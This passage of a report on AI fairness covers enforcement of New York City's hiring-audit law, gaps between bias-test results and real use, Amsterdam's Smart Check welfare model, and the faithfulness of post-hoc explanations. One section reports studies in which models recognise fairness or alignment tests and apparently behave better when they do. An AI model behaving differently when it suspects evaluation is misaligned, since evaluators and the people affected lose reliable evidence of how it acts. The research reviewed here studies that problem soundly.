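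The researchers list many possible explanations for the 95% figure, so it is not necessarily the share of employers that broke the law. An employer may not use a covered tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law or still be looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and kept the result private to avoid legal trouble, or posted it somewhere hard to find. It may also have sent its notices by email or post.

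Some of these employers would be breaking the law, since nobody may use a covered tool while waiting for an auditor, while others would be complying. An outsider finds the same empty web page in both cases and has no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could calculate the share of employers that visibly complied, but not the share that broke the law.

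Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report says that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. The same caution applies to this comparison. Such software often includes automated screening, but an employer may not use that feature, may not hire in New York, or may give the output too little weight for the law to apply.

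Employers also have reasons not to publish audit results. A posted ratio below 0.80 could help a regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, and no federal body has promised to protect employers for figures they publish under a local law. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers that expect a bad result therefore have more reason than others to avoid an audit or hide its findings. The published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones, but nobody knows by how much.

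### How the city enforced the law

The city's penalty schedule, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2022) reproduced, sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The law doesn't specify whether the fine applies per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that fines would be drastically higher if applied per applicant.

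The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer that used a tool without obtaining an audit, posting a summary or giving notice, but does not list a bad audit result as a reason to report. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law. Mayuga said complaints were few and described the department's approach as "education-first".

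In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The low number is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law, because complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also can't easily report a missing audit when they don't know whether the employer needed one.

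The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt give the fullest account of these findings in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

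The agency had taken the 32 names from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had already published audits. The difference between one and 17 is good evidence that the agency's checks were superficial. It can't be used to estimate how many employers in the city break the law, because the sample left out every employer that hadn't published an audit.

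Wright and colleagues had blamed the law for this passivity, writing that it gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller's staff concluded instead that the agency could act on its own initiative but rarely did. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints, closer review of audits, and help from the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to look for violations beyond those people reported. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the Comptroller had found, though it said it might look at some.

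A month later, in January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Samuel Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to head the agency. Its first priorities under him were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). In May, council member Julie Won introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office within the agency. The office would take complaints about AI in hiring, housing and credit and recommend action, but it could not issue fines.

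By autumn, AI was more prominent in the agency's plans. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine wanted to regulate AI by enforcing existing laws, which include Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, described the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advised companies to list the hiring tools they use. It is unclear whether any of this led to a fine over a bias audit in 2026.

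### The case for the law and the objections to it

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that it produced the first public figures on how often employers' software selects people of each race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would normally have to pursue a complaint to learn these rates, but now anyone can read some of them. Gerchick and colleagues could expose random test data, reused results and missing applicants only because employers had to publish something. They have released the combined dataset, so others can check or extend their work.

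The law's supporters hoped publication would also change behaviour. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the research institute Data & Society, described the law's purpose as making employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. Applicants could then avoid biased employers, and employers would demand fairer tools. There is little evidence that this has happened. An applicant who needs work may not be able to turn down an employer over an impact ratio, and pooled figures may not describe that employer. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

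Employers have objections too. During drafting, one commenter objected that the definition could still cover many tools that nobody would normally call AI. Employers are responsible for auditing software that someone else built, usually without access to its training data or inner workings. No law makes them publish figures on bias among their human recruiters, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.85 for the software can't tell whether a person would do better or worse. This last point is a fair reason to read the figures cautiously, but it supports publishing more about hiring, including the results of human decisions, rather than less about software.

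The objection about legal risk is stronger. An employer that posts an impact ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to people who might sue it, while a competitor that posts nothing faces a small chance of a small initial fine. Protecting employers from lawsuits over their audits would remove this disadvantage, but it would also take evidence away from applicants who had suffered discrimination. Tougher enforcement against employers that publish nothing would reduce the disadvantage and let applicants keep that evidence.

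Auditors complained to Groves and colleagues about the difficulty of getting data from employers and developers. In nine of the 17 interviews, they also raised the four-fifths rule, which they considered flawed but had to address because their clients cared about it. Because the city sets no pass mark, auditors are left applying the rule's 0.80 threshold unofficially, with no guidance from the city on what a client should do after falling below it.

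Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency for a permanent public archive. The archive would stop employers from replacing old results unnoticed and would spare researchers hundreds of hours of searching. It would not reveal which employers have decided the law doesn't apply to them. To identify those employers, the city would have to require all employers to declare their automated screening tools, including any they consider exempt, and explain how much weight they give each tool's output.

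## Whether test results hold in actual use

Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The same result can support one conclusion well and another badly. A good score on a bias benchmark may be strong evidence about how a model answers the benchmark's questions, but an employer or a bank wants to know whether a product built on the model treats people fairly. Getting from "the model scored well on a bias test" to "the product treats people fairly" takes four assumptions:

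- The test measures the kind of unfairness that could occur in the product.
- The developer tested the version that people use.
- The test conditions resemble real use.
- Anyone who repeated the test would get much the same result.

If one of these is false, the published score can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A model can pass one bias test and fail another. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) first confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-4 did well on existing tests. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. It also treated groups much the same in a test of generated text and in 70 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two tests adapted from psychology.

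One was a version of the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with positive or negative words. The researchers asked each model to go through a list of words and write one of two group labels after each. If a and b are the labels, and X_a and X_b are the words that stereotypes link to each, the score is:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a)+N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a)+N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

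The score depends on how many words the model gives to the label they are stereotypically associated with. An even split scores 0, and a completely stereotyped split scores 1. In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. With "white" and "black" as the labels, GPT-4 scored 1, because it gave all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black".

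That last result overstates the bias, since "black" and "white" are also colour words with other meanings, as in "a black mood". When the researchers used African and Arab names instead, the bias was smaller but still present, and with Asian and Hispanic names they found none. Across all eight models, they found some bias in 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

The other test asked models to make decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive post. This result shows that BBQ can miss a bias. But the test doesn't measure how often a product would discriminate, because it forces a choice between two people and the researchers designed the choices around known stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively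 Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that psychologists also dispute what the original association test measures in people. The study found that reasoning before answering reduces some of this bias in models, so a score from a model that answers at once may not apply to one that reasons first.

A test can also measure the quality of a model's output without measuring how that output affects people. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) had five small models summarise CVs for an employer hiring a social worker. They generated 250 CVs and paired each with four names, typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each model's scores were about equal across the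 four groups, and Llama-2-7B scored highest overall, so a developer could reasonably have chosen it and called it fair.

Zollo and colleagues then had another language model play the hiring manager. Using Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white candidates for interview at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same CV. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%. A real manager might behave differently, but most of the bias seems to have come from the summaries, because it shrank considerably when Zollo and colleagues hid the names from the summarising model but showed them to the simulated manager.

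Test results also depend on which output is tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%, but the jobs suggested for men leaned only slightly more towards management. A developer that tested only job suggestions would have found little difference. The versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men, and these words accounted for a large part of the pay gap. When the descriptions were identical, a man's name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models given the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four given the role of a senior expert.

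### Whether people use the version that the developer tested

A new version of a model can have a different bias from the old one, or the opposite bias. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of applications for about 6,000 real job postings. The two applications in each pair were identical except for a typically white or typically Black name, and the model answered yes or no to a telephone interview. These are some of the results, with a positive figure meaning that the model said yes more often to white names:

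| Model | Released | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

None of the study's models released after 2023 significantly favoured white names, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap between men and women either. Although the study is weak evidence about the whole 2023 generation, because it included only one model from that year, it is good evidence that a result for one version doesn't carry over to the next. If a developer replaces the model behind a product without announcing it, an employer may keep relying on a bias test of the old model.

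When a developer tests a model matters for the same reason. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten models before and after post-training, in which a developer trains a model on selected examples to follow instructions and social norms. Post-training increased the models' preference for women by 396%, their preference for Black candidates by 413%, and their penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the initial effects were small. Across the 20 finished models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical white candidates, while disabled candidates were 6% less likely to be hired. Human employers in earlier experiments penalised disability much more, giving disabled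 candidates 41% fewer positive responses. Still, a developer that tested only for race and sex would have missed the one group in this study that the models put at a disadvantage.

Deployers and users then make their own changes. Most products add a system prompt, whereas Anthropic ran BBQ without one. Keita and colleagues found different results for a "recruiter" and a "senior expert", which shows that even a short description of the model's role can alter a result. User settings can also have an effect. Zollo and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women at different values of the "guidance scale", which users can adjust. At the lowest value, the pictures were about equally sexualised. From the middle of the range upwards, those of Latina women were far more sexualised than the rest. A developer testing only at the lowest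 value would have found almost no disparity.

### Whether test conditions resemble real use

Bias tests for hiring often give the model only a CV and a short instruction, but an employer would normally also describe the company and what it is looking for. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added such details to see whether a good result would hold. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open models (Gemma-2 27B, two sizes of Gemma-3 and Mistral Small 24B). Each model decided whether to interview candidates whose CVs differed only in signs of race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

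With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and racial gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With details about Meta, Mistral's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in the three commercial models. Averaged over the four instructions, the gaps reached 12 points, and for some combinations of model, added details and instruction they reached 15. All these gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

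The anti-bias instructions failed under more realistic conditions, even though they were still in the prompts. Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the gap in the Meta test, but the gap returned when the researchers added the 10% limit. Race and sex never appeared in the stated reasons. Karvonen and Marks wondered whether Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gap remained about as large when they deleted it. Removing names from CVs would not necessarily help either, because the models also favoured candidates who belonged to alumni groups of historically Black colleges.

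Changing the model's internal activity worked better. The researchers recorded this activity while the model read about people from each group, and took the average difference between the groups as the model's representation of race or sex. When the model later read a CV, they moved its activity along that dimension to the midpoint between the two groups. This reduced the gaps in the open models to below 2.5 points, but lowered their scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A business that can only send prompts to a commercial model can't make this correction itself because it has no access to the model's internal activity.

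Karvonen and Marks's scenarios were still simpler than real hiring and typically lacked a detailed job description. That omission could affect the direction of the bias as well as its size. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in a Japanese context, notes that many tests find a preference for women, but that ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job descriptions in male-dominated fields when it assessed candidates.

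Tests and actual use can also differ in language. Developers run most of their published bias tests in English, but a model learns different associations from text in other languages. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) examines explicit and implicit bias across languages and cites evidence that the two often diverge, so a model that scores well on explicit bias in a user's own language could still have implicit bias. Bias can also vary by dialect within English. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, describes earlier research in which models expressed positive views of African Americans but made highly negative associations when only a speaker's dialect indicated race. Changing the name on a CV written in standard English would not reveal this.

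Products with memory also give the model information from earlier conversations, which a test with a fixed question leaves out. Zollo and colleagues examined a simpler case by placing up to five exchanges about mathematics or health before a prompt designed to provoke offensive remarks about gay people. The smaller Gemma-2-2B appeared more biased than Gemma-2-9B without the earlier exchanges, but less biased with them. Remembered facts about a user, such as their religion or a disability, could have a larger effect than unrelated conversation, but this experiment did not test that. Raman and colleagues want deployers to disclose how they personalise their systems. Testers would then at least know what to vary.

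### Whether models behave differently because a test looks like a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often recognise when they are being tested. That evidence concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended, rather than fairness tests. Two other studies from 2026 are more directly relevant to fairness.

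Lukk asked 14 models to assess requests for charitable aid. Some prompts were transparent tests that showed the same request under several names. Others disguised the comparison by giving the claimants different circumstances, and varied the combinations of names and circumstances so that the effect of race could still be calculated. When the models divided $10,000 among the claimants, the racial disparity was $36 in the transparent tests and $121 in the disguised ones. The direction of the bias also depended on the question. Models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking them side by side.

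These figures could mean that models behave better when they recognise a test. A simpler explanation is that models can see, without suspecting a test, that identical requests deserve identical amounts. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found support for both explanations. The models they tested ranked otherwise identical job, loan and medical cases equally every time, even when the only difference was a hobby or neighbourhood instead of race. But when asked the purpose of these comparisons, the models volunteered that they were fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, compared with 2% for the disguised tests. Recognition and identical content always occurred together, so the study can't separate their effects.

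Vohra and Ravikiran also provide some of the best evidence that current models show little bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing only the applicants' names. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups in hiring, lending and medical triage. For ranking job applicants, but not borrowers or patients, the data were precise enough to rule out a racial penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk had found.

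These results are consistent with those of Karvonen and Marks, who also found almost no bias with simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, with none of the company details that produced the large gaps in 2025. The newer models might do better with those details too, but a test without them can't show whether they do.

### Whether the result would be the same next time

Developers often use one language model to write hostile prompts for testing another, a form of red teaming. Zollo and colleagues had seven models each write 1,000 prompts intended to provoke offensive replies about women, then tried all of them on four chatbots. Across all the prompts, Llama3-8B was the most easily provoked, but on those written by Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B looked like the least biased of the four. A developer that used only Mistral-7B to write prompts would have reported an accurate rate but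 wrongly concluded that Llama3-8B was the least biased.

Chance can also affect a model's fairness before testing begins. Zollo and colleagues cite research in which fairness changed with small differences in how researchers split the data between training and testing, and with the order of the training data. A random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, commonly determines both. Two models built from the same data and code can therefore differ in fairness even when their developers made the same decisions.

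Even a model that never changes will get different results on different samples of people. Suppose a tool selects 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women, a true gap of 5 percentage points, and a developer tests it on 500 of each. The standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.525 \times 0.475}{500} + \frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{500}} \approx 3.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

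About one such test in six would show a gap of less than 2 points in either direction. A developer that ran ten tests on fresh samples would have about an 82% chance of getting at least one result that small, and could publish only that one. The chance would be lower with repeated splits of a single dataset, because the splits overlap, but the developer would have the same temptation to publish selectively. Zollo and colleagues call this way of arriving at a favourable test "d-hacking", short for discrimination hacking, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Readers can guard against it only if the developer reports how many tests it ran and how much the results varied.

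A test's design can affect its results as much as the characteristic it is meant to study. In Vohra and Ravikiran's ranking tests, the advantage of appearing first on the list was about as large as any racial or gender difference they measured. In a smaller sample, rewording the instructions at first seemed to shift the results against Black candidates by 0.32, but the Black and white names had appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the shift fell to 0.01.

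### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tested a welfare tool for bias, corrected it and tested it again on live applications, so the early results can be compared with the later ones. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the tool with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and they published their findings in 2025. The Pulitzer Center, which funded reporting on the case, says the city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. Rotterdam, by contrast, had told Lighthouse Reports that it never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

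Smart Check selected welfare applications for investigation. It calculated a risk score from 15 pieces of information, none of which explicitly stated the applicant's sex or ethnic background, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home, but a flag did not mean a refusal. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of cases and avoid bias. It chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect, and brought in academics and consultants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

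The city had to choose a measure of fairness. These are the figures for its original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because needless investigations harm people and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Equalising the second measure would still leave the third unequal, since the figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants in the data did not need investigating, compared with 40% of the others.

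The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. Overall, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the city's caseworkers were.

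To correct this, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application. The corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the city had not tried to correct other disparities, and the new weights widened one of them, the original model's tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents more often than other people.

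The City of Amsterdam then described the pilot in a public register of government algorithms. Its entry listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and cited the city's own bias analysis. A reader would have had good reason to expect a fair system, since the city had tested the model on its own residents and corrected the problem it found.

From June to August 2023, the model screened all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigation. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

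The model probably flagged too many people for investigation because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for the wider population. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people receiving welfare. Raising the threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the bias, because the pilot lasted only three months. Inconsistent judgements may also have contributed, because the city admitted that its staff's decisions about which cases needed investigating were open to interpretation. Nobody can say whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly, because the model had entirely replaced them at that stage.

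Some of the earlier figures were also hard to reproduce. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals. It could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the corrected model showed the same general pattern as those in its published bias report, but differed by more than rounding could explain. The city discovered the reversed bias, which its tests before the pilot had not shown, because it kept comparing groups once the model was in use.

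## Explanations of automated decisions and whether they are faithful

Amsterdam chose a model whose workings people could inspect, yet Lighthouse Reports still found it hard to explain why the model's bias had reversed. Knowing how a model works in general is different from knowing why it flagged one person. A general explanation of a credit model might list the information it uses and how much each item counts, while an explanation of a single decision gives one applicant the reasons she did not get a loan.

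Some models, such as a short list of rules, are simple enough that people can read them to see how they reach a decision. Others combine thousands or millions of numbers in ways nobody can follow, so developers use separate software to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. This explanation is faithful if it reports what determined the output, but it can sound sensible without being faithful.

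*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to explain a credit model's prediction. According to the letter, the main reason was the requested repayment period of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 months among approved applicants. To produce such a letter, one method estimates which inputs mattered to the credit model's prediction, and a language model then turns the estimates into prose. The letter is clear and specific, but an applicant could not detect a mistake in either step.

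### What different people need from an explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list three things an explanation can do for a person who receives an unfavorable decision: help her understand it, give her grounds to contest it, or tell her what to change next time. An applicant whose file contains a stranger's missed payments needs grounds to contest the decision, and advice to earn more would not help her.

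A deployer needs to know when to overrule the system. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the COMPAS risk score ignores the seriousness of the current charge and that many judges may not know this. A judge who knows about the omission can allow for it when deciding whether to follow the score.

A regulator usually wants to know whether a system treats groups differently over thousands of decisions. Explanations of single decisions are poorly suited to showing this, and Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistical analysis instead. New York's financial regulator took that approach with the Apple Card.

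Whoever supplies an explanation has interests of their own. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a developer debugging its own model with a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. The developer wants to find the real cause of an error, while the bank has a reason to pick whichever defensible explanation is hardest to dispute.

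### Dividing a score among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Developers use the same calculation to divide a model's score among its inputs, or features.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and postcode and gives an applicant a risk score of 0.80, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0.60. The calculation treats a feature as unknown by replacing the applicant's value with that of a reference applicant, such as a typical approved borrower.

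| What the model knows about the applicant | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Neither income nor postcode | 0.30 |
| Income only | 0.50 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

If income comes first, it adds 0.20 and postcode then adds 0.30. If postcode comes first, it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.40. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders:

$$\text{income} = \frac{0.20 + 0.40}{2} = 0.30 \qquad \text{postcode} = \frac{0.30 + 0.10}{2} = 0.20$$

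The two values add up to 0.50, exactly the difference between the applicant's score and the starting score of 0.30. Much of the method's appeal is that it accounts for the whole difference.

However, the split depends on the reference applicant, and *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that the Shapley rule does not determine which reference to use. If the reference applicant lived in the same postcode as the real one, the comparison would start at 0.40. Income would then receive the whole 0.40 difference and postcode would receive nothing. A bank could remove postcode from its explanation this way without making an arithmetical error.

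Neither version mentions race. If the city is segregated, postcode may stand in for race, and the model could give Black applicants worse scores without receiving race as an input. The explanation "income 0.30, postcode 0.20" would still be a correct calculation, but it wouldn't show why postcode predicts risk or which group its use disadvantages.

An explanation can give race a tiny share of the importance even when race is an input. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which describes a tool for finding bias in software, reports a test on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records. Race had an importance of only 0.010, but the ratio between racial groups' rates of favourable predictions was 0.564, far below four-fifths. Other features correlated with race probably carried most of its influence, an effect that a survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), calls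 "correlation laundering". The tool trains its own stand-in model, so this result illustrates the problem but is not evidence about any product.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that an auditor cannot reliably treat a large share for postcode as a warning sign when postcode is closely correlated with another feature and about equally useful for prediction. Retraining the model with a different random seed could move postcode from third place to eighth, so an audit of one trained model would be no better than chance at flagging it. The paper's remedy is to train many models and combine their results, which an auditor with only black-box access cannot do.

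Even a correct set of Shapley values may direct an applicant's attention to the wrong things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in credit refusal notices. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together:

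| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. If a model applies a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so both would appear irrelevant.

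### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's information that would have changed the decision. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. The lender does not have to reveal how the model works, and the applicant learns something she can check or act on.

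Software finds such an explanation by searching for the altered application closest to the real one that produces the desired result:

$$\text{choose } x' \text{ to minimise } d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here x is the real application, x′ the altered one, f the model, y′ the desired result and d a measure of the distance between the applications.

One decision can have several true counterfactual explanations. In the bank example, giving the applicant the reference borrower's income would cut her score from 0.80 to 0.40, and giving her the reference borrower's postcode would cut it to 0.50. Either change alone would get her the loan. "You would have been approved with a higher income" and "you would have been approved at a different address" are both true, but only the second is likely to prompt a question about race.

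Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations to choose from for each person in a German credit dataset with 20 features. Fewer than half of the explanations that worked for one type of model also worked for another type that had made the same decision. A rejected applicant who makes the suggested changes could therefore be rejected again if the bank has since replaced its model.

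The choice of distance measure also affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then looked for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. One distance measure produced impossible answers, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. Another produced realistic ones. A Black student with an exam score of 28 would have received an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white, while white students needed only a different exam score.

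That is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But an explanation that changes only the exam score would not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to change the result. A bank can truthfully tell every rejected applicant what income would have got them approved while its model also penalises them for their race.

### How much explanation methods disagree

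Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model and got markedly different results. One method gave the first feature a strong influence, while another put the most weight on the ninth. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving them.

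*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the median correlation between different methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical order. It defends the methods by arguing that disagreement is to be expected, since one may measure how sensitive the score is to a small change in a feature and another how the applicant differs from a reference group. This is a good answer for a researcher who knows which quantity each method measures, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and no account of how the bank produced it.

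Explanations can mislead even when only one method is used. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that affects a prediction and positive for one that does not, though the proof does not show how often this happens in practice. In another test, Bordt and colleagues found that Shapley explanations of a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything sensible.

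Tests of faithfulness can conflict. One test checks whether the stated reasons are enough on their own to produce the decision, and another checks whether removing them changes the decision. Suppose an applicant has two problems, each serious enough to cause a refusal. An explanation that lists only one passes the first test and fails the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a developer that describes its explanations as faithful should state which test they passed.

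### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of adding explanations to unreadable ones. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the rest, and the people affected can't tell which cases those are.

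An approximation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using different information from the model. ProPublica fitted a regression and found that COMPAS scores were linked to race after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that the regression was only an approximation, so it could not show that COMPAS itself used race. Her objection does not apply to the unequal error rates, which ProPublica calculated directly.

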